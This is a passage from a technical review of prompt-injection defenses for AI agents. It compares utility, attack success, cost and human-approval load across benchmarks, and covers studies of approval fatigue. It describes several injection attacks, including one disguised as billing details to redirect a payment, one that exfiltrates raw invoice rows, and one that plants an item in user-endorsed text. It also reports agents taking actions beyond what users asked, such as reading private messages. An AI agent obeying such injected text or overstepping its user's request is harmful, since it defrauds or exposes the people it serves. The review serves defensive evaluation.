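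When a model already resists most attacks, a defense has less to prevent, but it can still block as much legitimate work as it would with a weaker model. Ma and colleagues tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a 2026 model, on three of AgentDojo's suites. Without a defense, fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. The PIGuard filter reduced that rate to zero but also cut benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%.

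ActGuard's results on AgentDyn also depend on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, it lowered attack success from 51.07% to 2.14% without reducing benign utility. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it lowered attack success from 5.36% to zero, but benign utility fell from 70.00% to 60.00%, a loss of six tasks.

Ma and colleagues also compared five models using AutoDojo, an automated attacker. In AutoDojo, a language model writes an injection, is told how many times it succeeded, and revises it, with six rounds for each attack goal. The attacker is not told which defense is running, and the same injection has to work on agents handling different user requests. The table gives benign utility on the same three AgentDojo suites, followed by the success rate of the fixed attack or AutoDojo, whichever was higher.

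| Model | No defense: utility | No defense: attacks | PIGuard: utility | PIGuard: attacks | CaMeL: utility | CaMeL: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 58.6% | 43.9% | 28.0% | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 50.4% | 33.3% | 4.6% | 28.1% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 1.8% | 47.4% | 0.8% | 40.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 8.7% | 47.4% | 5.1% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
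| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 22.6% | 45.6% | 10.5% | 38.6% | 0.8% |

With GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL lowered utility by 40 points and attack success by 59 points. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it lowered utility by 30 points and attack success by only 1.3. Some newer models are still vulnerable, though. Attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Flash succeeded 22.6% of the time without a defense. CaMeL's utility loss also doesn't shrink steadily as the undefended agent improves. It was 25 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 51 with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which completed the most tasks without a defense.

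Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a successful attack does. Suppose a share *q* of runs contains an injection, a defense lowers utility by Δ*U* whether or not there is an attack, and it lowers attack success by Δ*A*. The defense pays for itself if the average harm from a successful attack, measured in completed tasks, exceeds

$$h = \frac{\Delta U}{q\,\Delta A}$$

On AgentDyn, DRIFT lowers GPT-4o's utility by 23.3 points (Δ*U*) and the attack success rate by 37.0 points (Δ*A*). If we assume that one run in a hundred contains an injection, DRIFT is worth using only if a successful attack does at least as much harm as losing 63 completed tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, DRIFT lowers utility by 43.3 points. The hand-written attacks succeed only 3.0% of the time without a defense, so even if DRIFT blocked all of them, the threshold would be about 1,400 tasks. An attack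 that steals a company password could easily do that much harm, unlike one that adds an unwanted calendar entry.

### The case for guarantees that do not depend on the model

The low attack success rates for newer models apply only to the attacks that researchers tried. *AgentDyn* notes that recent models have probably been trained on widely used attack wordings, and that research on attacks lags behind research on defenses. A model's resistance could also change when its developer releases a new version.

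Adaptive attacks, which change in response to the results of earlier attempts, also defeat many detectors and other heuristic defenses. In Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but AutoDojo's adaptive attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The fixed attack put an obvious instruction in the bill, and PIGuard removed most of it. AutoDojo's version looked like ordinary billing information with the attacker's account as the payee, so PIGuard passed it unchanged and the agent paid the attacker.

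PIGuard's protection of DeepSeek-v4-Pro was also weaker than the fixed attacks suggested. AutoDojo succeeded in 8.2% of cases against the defended agent, a higher rate than the fixed attacks achieved with no defense. Without AutoDojo's success rate against the undefended agent, however, it is hard to tell how much protection PIGuard still provided.

On 61 AgentDojo cases, He and colleagues gave an automated attacker much more information. It had a description of the defense, could make up to 200 attempts per case, and could see what the defense blocked.

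| Model and defense | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, MELON | 0.00% | 81.97% |
| Gemini 2.5, PIGuard | 4.92% | 52.46% |
| Gemini 2.5, PromptArmor | 0.00% | 29.51% |
| Gemini 2.5, AttriGuard | 0.00% | 6.56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, PIGuard | 0.00% | 55.74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, PromptArmor | 0.00% | 40.98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Meta SecAlign | 1.64% | 24.59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, AttriGuard | 0.00% | 9.84% |

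PromptArmor uses a language model to remove injected instructions from tool results. AttriGuard, He and colleagues' own defense, runs each step again with the instructions in the tool results weakened, and blocks any tool call that does not reappear. It resisted the attack best, but its designers also adapted the attack for this test, and they acknowledge that AttriGuard offers no proof of security.

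Real attackers would usually know less than the one in this test, but they might be able to try many times. If each attempt against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 agent had an independent 1.8% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed with probability

$$1-(1-0.018)^{100} \approx 84\%$$

An injection that fails once will often fail again, so real attempts are not independent and the true figure could be much lower. But an attack success rate that looks small in a benchmark can be too high for an agent that reads thousands of messages from strangers.

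Developers could retrain a detector on AutoDojo's injections, but Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker could then run the same search against the new detector. They found that CaMeL and ROPE, which check where the values in a tool call came from, gave the strongest protection. Rewording an injection does not change its source, so it does not help an attacker pass this check. The check also works the same way for any model the agent uses.

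Such a guarantee covers only what the policies specify. All the recorded successful attacks on CaMeL were in the Travel suite, where some attacks only try to change which hotel the agent recommends. An incorrect policy could also let a harmful tool call through.

### Running time and tokens

Language models are usually billed by the token, and agents send their growing context to the model at every step. He and colleagues measured agents' running time and token use under attack on AgentDojo. The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column divides the average running time by the share of tasks completed, so it includes time spent on failed runs.

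| Defense | Seconds per case | Input tokens per case | User tasks completed | Seconds per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 11,924 | 33.2% | 35 |
| PIGuard | 6.7 | 4,088 | 11.0% | 61 |
| AttriGuard | 32.4 | 12,804 | 52.8% | 61 |
| IPIGuard | 102.9 | 43,862 | 59.6% | 173 |
| CaMeL | 165.5 | 126,572 | 42.2% | 392 |

CaMeL took about 14 times as long as the undefended agent and used more than ten times as many input tokens. With Llama-3.3-70B, it took about seven times as long and used four times as many. IPIGuard, which plans tool calls in advance but allows unplanned reading, was also slow with both models. Wang and colleagues suggest that CaMeL takes so much time and so many tokens partly because it repeatedly has to repair generated code that can't run.

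With PIGuard, the agent averaged 6.7 seconds per run, compared with 11.5 seconds undefended, but it completed only a third as many tasks. When a filter removes information an agent needs, the agent may stop early and skip its remaining calls. PIGuard's average run took about a fifth as long as AttriGuard's, but the two defenses took the same time per completed task.

Attacks can also distort the undefended baseline. AttriGuard runs steps twice, so it should use about twice as many tokens as an undefended agent, as it did with Llama. With Gemini, it used only about 7% more input tokens, which He et al. attribute to the undefended agent using extra tokens to carry out the attackers' tasks. Their token counts exclude any additional models that a defense uses, but their running times include them.

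The cost figures in *ActGuard* come from AgentDyn's longer tasks and are weighted to reflect the different prices of input and output tokens. The paper labels them as results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the utility figures in the same table match the paper's GPT-4o-mini results, so it is unclear which model the costs are for.

| Defense | Weighted tokens (millions) | Seconds per task | Utility under attack, as listed |
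|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.50 | 53.5 | 35.36% |
| Tool filter | 0.78 | 24.6 | 5.36% |
| ActGuard | 19.48 | 105.7 | 47.50% |
| DRIFT | 19.83 | 236.8 | 19.11% |
| PIGuard | 28.38 | 117.9 | 3.21% |
| CaMeL | 30.94 | 212.2 | 0.00% |

The tool filter used 5% as many tokens as the undefended agent and took less than half the time. It often removes a tool that the task will need later, so the agent can stop after a few steps. Wang and colleagues warn that a defense can use fewer tokens by rejecting actions early, which reduces utility. If the listed completion rates come from the same runs, the tool filter took about 460 seconds per completed task, three times as long as the undefended agent.

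Failed runs can be long. PIGuard saved time on AgentDojo but more than doubled the running time on AgentDyn, perhaps because the agent kept calling tools whose results the filter had removed. CaMeL used twice as many tokens there as the undefended agent and completed no tasks, so its tokens per completed task is undefined.

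## Recovering lost work through human approval

When an isolation defense blocks a tool call, the software can show the call to the user and run it if the user agrees. This recovers some of the lost work but interrupts the user. Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that published comparisons leave out this option and so overstate how much work is lost to isolation.

### The dispute over the baseline

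Their argument has five steps:

1. Agents that can do harm usually ask a person before they act. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, runs read-only tools on its own but needs the user's approval for other calls.
2. A benchmark runs all of an undefended agent's calls without asking anyone. The agent's score is therefore what it would achieve if a person approved every risky action.
3. When a benchmark tests an isolated agent, a call that breaks the policy simply fails. The score is what this agent would achieve with no help at all.
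4. Subtracting one score from the other compares an agent that gets unlimited help with one that gets none, so the loss looks too large.
5. An agent with labels needs approval only for calls that break its policy, whereas an agent without labels needs it for every consequential call. With the same amount of help, the agent with labels might complete as many tasks and interrupt the user less.

The account of how benchmarks score agents is accurate. Costa and colleagues measured losses of 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1 by comparing Fides, whose policies blocked calls outright, with an agent whose calls all ran. But the argument applies only to work lost to blocked calls. If a CaMeL program has no step for a one-time password, or a tool filter has removed the email tool, the agent never proposes the missing call, so the user has nothing to approve.

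### Human-intervention load and TCR@k

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures that count how often a person has to step in. Let *τ*<sub>*i*</sub> be the agent's run on task *i*, and let *S*<sub>*i*</sub> be the set of runs that complete this task. Let *v*(*τ*) be the number of interventions in a run, which for a simple approval system is the number of calls that need approval. The human-intervention load is the total number of interventions over all the tasks the agent completes:

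$$\text{load} = \sum_{i:\ \tau_i \in S_i} v(\tau_i)$$

TCR@*k* is the share of all *n* tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* interventions each:

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\,i : \tau_i \in S_i \text{ and } v(\tau_i) \le k\,\}\bigr|$$

TCR@0 is completion without help, and TCR@∞ is completion with unlimited help.

Take the four invented tasks that illustrated benign utility earlier, and suppose that Dana wants two consequential things done.

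| User task | Agent without labels | Agent with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize today's email | done, 0 requests | done, 0 requests |
| Do what Dana's email asks | done, 2 requests | done, 2 requests |
| Add a dentist appointment | done, 1 request | done, 0 requests |
| Find an hour that suits five colleagues | not done, 3 requests | not done, 1 request |

The load is 3 for the agent without labels and 2 for the agent with them, since requests in failed runs don't count. TCR@0 is 25% without labels and 50% with them. TCR@1 is 50% for both agents, and both complete 75% of tasks when two or more interventions are allowed. The usual comparison reports a loss of 25 points because it compares the agent without labels given unlimited help (75%) with the labeled agent given none (50%). When both agents get the same amount of help in this example, the labels don't lower the completion rate, and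 with no help they raise it by 25 points.

Kolluri and colleagues leave out failed runs because most of them consisted of repeated attempts at blocked actions, which a person would soon stop. But a real user would still have to answer the first few approval requests in those runs. An agent can also have a low approval load because it completes few tasks, so the load means little without the completion rate.

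### Endorsing text or approving actions

The planner in Fides has no information about which calls the policies will block, so it can't plan around them. Kolluri and colleagues therefore built Prudentia, a version of Fides in which each tool's description includes its policy and the planner tracks whether its context is still trusted. The planner can then, for example, make a booking before it reads an untrusted email.

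Before Prudentia's planner reads the contents of a variable, it must call a planning tool and explain why it needs the text, why a quarantined model can't do the job, and which protected calls will follow. The tool only acknowledges the explanation. This step is meant to make the planner look for another way before it taints its context.

If the planner still needs the text, it can request the user's endorsement. If the user vouches for the text, the software changes its label from untrusted to trusted, and the planner's context stays trusted. The planner can also read the text without endorsement, but its context then becomes permanently untrusted, and the user has to approve each protected call separately.

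Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the difference with a harmless email that contains a TODO list of ten items, each of which needs a protected call. If the user endorses the email, the agent can work through the whole list after that one decision. Otherwise, the user has to approve all ten calls. In general, *m* protected calls require *m* approvals but only one endorsement. Kolluri and colleagues instruct the planner to ask for endorsement only if it predicts more than one protected call, because endorsement saves no decisions when there is one call and adds an unnecessary decision when there are none.

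In one test run, the user asked for a summary of a day's appointments and a link to reset a password. Prudentia noted that neither request needed a protected call, read the calendar entries and the email without endorsement, and finished without asking the user anything.

An endorsement covers only the variables that the planner names. If one of the ten items directs the agent to a web page with more instructions, the agent needs a second endorsement or has to continue in an untrusted context. A planner that chooses badly may interrupt the user more often or fail the task, but it can't bypass the policy, because the same software checks every call.

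Prudentia has no equivalent of endorsement for private data. Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting users release a document permanently, because whether sharing is appropriate depends on the situation. Users instead approve each call that would share private data.

### Results on AgentDojo

The comparison includes four agents. The *ordinary* agent has no labels and asks for approval before every consequential call. The *labels only* agent adds labels and policies, so it asks only when a call breaks a policy. Fides and Prudentia also hide untrusted data in variables. Apart from GPT-4o, the models are OpenAI reasoning models from 2025. The figures are averages over five runs, with completion rates in percent.

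| Model | Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@∞ | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 28.0 | 63.1 | 72.2 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | Labels only | 38.4 | 66.6 | 72.2 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o | Fides | 50.3 | 54.6 | 56.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 42.5 | 58.4 | 61.4 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | Ordinary | 24.3 | 54.4 | 62.5 | 48.2 |
| o3-mini | Labels only | 35.5 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| o3-mini | Fides | 50.1 | 60.8 | 64.3 | 18.8 |
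| o3-mini | Prudentia | 59.1 | 66.1 | 69.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | Ordinary | 32.8 | 62.9 | 70.1 | 48.6 |
| o4-mini | Labels only | 42.5 | 66.0 | 70.1 | 34.6 |
| o4-mini | Fides | 53.2 | 68.5 | 75.7 | 36.8 |
| o4-mini | Prudentia | 59.4 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary | 35.1 | 63.2 | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | Labels only | 43.4 | 66.2 | 72.3 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 | Fides | 57.1 | 72.7 | 78.9 | 41.3 |
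| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 72.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 7.3 |

The usual comparison gives the ordinary agent unlimited help and the isolated agent none. With o3-mini, Fides trails by 12 points in this comparison, 50.1% to 62.5%. It leads by 26 points when neither agent gets help and by about two when both get unlimited help. With GPT-5, Prudentia shows no loss even in the usual comparison, completing 72.7% of tasks while the ordinary agent completed 72.3%.

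GPT-4o is an exception. With this model, Fides stayed 16 points behind the ordinary agent even with unlimited human help. Approval can't fix GPT-4o's trouble with variables, which also caused most of its loss in Costa and colleagues' tests.

Most of the gain from human approval comes from the first intervention. With GPT-5, Fides rose from 57.1% to 72.7% with one intervention and to 78.9% with unlimited interventions. AgentDojo's tasks are short, and the ordinary agent needed fewer than one approval per completed task on average, so few of them resemble the ten-item list, where endorsement saves the most. AgentDyn's longer tasks would be a better test, but agents in that benchmark are instructed not to ask for confirmation.

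In their summary, Kolluri and colleagues report that Prudentia achieves up to 9% higher completion than Fides without help and needs up to 1.9 times fewer interventions. The completion figure is the 9-point gain with o3-mini, and the intervention figure is the drop in load from 36.8 to 19.2 with o4-mini. The full results vary much more. With GPT-5, Prudentia's completion rate without help was almost 16 points higher than Fides's, and its load was less than a fifth as large. With GPT-4o, Prudentia's completion rate without help was 8 points lower, and its load was three times as large. With o3-mini, the small drop in load is within the variation between runs.

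The gains with o3-mini and o4-mini seem to come from two things. On data-independent tasks, Prudentia opened fewer variables needlessly, which raised task completion without human help by up to 25%. On data-dependent tasks, the choice between endorsement and approval helped cut human interventions by a factor of up to 2.5.

Prudentia's extra planning and longer instructions also make it more expensive than Fides. With GPT-4o, Prudentia cost an average of 3.9 to 6.3 US cents per task, depending on the suite, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for Fides. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce the cost.

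The approval loads also depend on the policies, which are the fairly loose ones Costa and colleagues used. A payment policy that also protected the account number would add an approval for every bill from an untrusted file.

### Results on WASP

On WASP, the web-browsing benchmark, Prudentia needed no interventions and no attack succeeded. The table compares Prudentia with the ordinary agent. An attack counts as successful here if it diverts the agent, even if the attacker doesn't reach their goal.

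| Model | Site | Completed, ordinary | Completed, Prudentia | Approvals per task, ordinary | Attack success, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GitLab | 64.6% | 75.0% | 2.87 | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o | Reddit | 36.1% | 55.6% | 1.56 | 47.2% |
| o1 | GitLab | 62.5% | 85.4% | 3.08 | 29.2% |
| o1 | Reddit | 47.2% | 50.0% | 1.67 | 36.1% |
| o3-mini | GitLab | 72.9% | 72.9% | 3.65 | 14.6% |
| o3-mini | Reddit | 25.0% | 58.3% | 1.08 | 61.1% |
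| o4-mini | GitLab | 64.6% | 72.9% | 3.06 | 25.0% |
| o4-mini | Reddit | 36.1% | 63.9% | 1.00 | 52.8% |

These figures are less impressive than they look. WASP has only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and the agent can do both without reading what anyone else wrote, so Prudentia never needed an endorsement. Kolluri and colleagues expect Fides to do about as well. Completion rose because the injections, present in every case, often confused the ordinary agent but never reached Prudentia's planner.

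### Whether people approve the right calls

Kolluri and colleagues counted each call that needed approval and, instead of testing people, assumed that a user would accept it in a harmless run and refuse it in an attack. They mention the risk of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see many prompts start to approve them without thinking, and leave the design of the prompts to future work. Three studies from 2026 suggest that their assumption about users is far too generous.

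Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest of these studies. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic also published the result to support an automated reviewer that it wanted users to adopt.

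In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. They may do so for reasons unrelated to safety, but they do seem to engage with a single question about a whole piece of work. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a system shouldn't treat many approvals in a row as a standing permission.

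What the approval prompt shows also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In their main example, the user wants to share only summary totals with an outside auditor. An injection makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks safe in an ordinary approval prompt.

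Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw only a short description of the action, 43.3% when they saw the exact details of the call, and 32.5% when they saw the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps. A fourth interface presented the same facts as the log but added a sentence on the combined effect, such as that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. Volunteers approved 24.2% of unsafe requests with this interface, the lowest rate of the four, although the difference from the log could be due to chance. Approval of harmless requests fell only from 91.7% with the short description to 85.8% with the fourth interface, but the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds.

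Labels could supply some of this information. Microsoft suggests that approval dialogs could highlight the origin of untrusted data and name any new recipients. Even with the best interface in the study, however, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They were probably more alert than usual, because half of the requests they saw were unsafe.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan found no sign that people judge each prompt better when they see fewer of them. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of these seven. Another group first set standing rules to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action. They saw 10.9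 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

Selection may explain part of that gap, since people who had forbidden a kind of action never saw prompts about it. The excessive actions also came from the agent, not an attacker, and some users may have welcomed them. Still, the group with rules blocked fewer excessive actions overall. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause fatigue, so Yan's result doesn't contradict the decline Anthropic measured over long sessions, but it means a lower load doesn't guarantee better decisions.

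Human approval is the ordinary agent's only protection, so if people miss most attacks, that agent is much less secure than Kolluri and colleagues assume in their comparison. Labels reduce the number of decisions that people can get wrong. But every task that an isolated agent recovers with help depends on one of those decisions, so the tasks gained between TCR@0 and TCR@1 have a weaker guarantee than those already counted in TCR@0.

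### An injection in endorsed text

None of the three studies tested endorsement, in which people judge a text rather than an action. A mistaken endorsement can do more damage than mistakenly approving a single action. Suppose an attacker has added an eleventh item to the ten-item list. If the user endorses the email without noticing the extra item, the planner treats it as trusted and can carry it out without further approval. If the user approves actions one by one, the attacker's action at least appears on the screen.

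The difference grows with the number of protected calls the attack needs. Suppose, for illustration, that a person has a 13.6% chance of noticing the attack at each decision, as in Anthropic's study, and that the decisions are independent. An attack that needs three calls gets past a single endorsement 86% of the time, but past three separate approvals only 0.864<sup>3</sup> ≈ 64% of the time. The true difference is likely to be smaller, because real decisions are not independent and someone who accepts the first call will probably accept the next. For an attack that needs one call, the two methods do equally well under this assumption.

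Endorsement works better when the text reveals the attack but the action doesn't. An order to ignore previous instructions is easy to see in a short email, whereas the request to send a file to the auditor looks normal. Neither method helps much against a line like the caterer's deposit on Bob's shared list, unless Bob knows that nobody hired a caterer. Hidden text is also a problem because the planner may read characters that the user's screen doesn't show.

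An agent could combine the two by reading the email, listing all the actions it wants to take, and asking the user to approve that list once. The user would make one decision, as with endorsement, but about actions rather than text. The software would then have to allow only the listed calls. Prudentia doesn't offer this.

### When nobody is there to ask

An agent that runs overnight can't get approval until morning. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the drawback of asking about every command is that the user can't start a large task and walk away. The agent could save its questions for later, but every step that depends on an answer would have to wait. TCR@0 is therefore the relevant score for an isolated agent that works unattended.

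The right baseline for such work is less clear. Kolluri and colleagues assume that an agent without labels would stop and ask, but many users have turned the questions off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. These users already have an agent that runs every call without help, which is what the undefended benchmark score measures. If they switched to Prudentia with o4-mini and answered no questions, they would gain protection that they currently lack, but completion on AgentDojo would fall from 70.1% to 59.4%. With GPT-5, completion would not fall.

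Anthropic's solution is to let a model answer permission requests instead of a person. Its automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models with the reviewer on. This is weak evidence for the reviewer, because only 0.09% succeeded on average with permission checks bypassed. The reviewer also hands decisions back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so an unattended agent can still get stuck.

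A system with labels could send its blocked calls to such a reviewer and finish more tasks while the user is away. But each of those calls would then depend on a model that an attacker might fool, which is the weakness isolation is meant to avoid.
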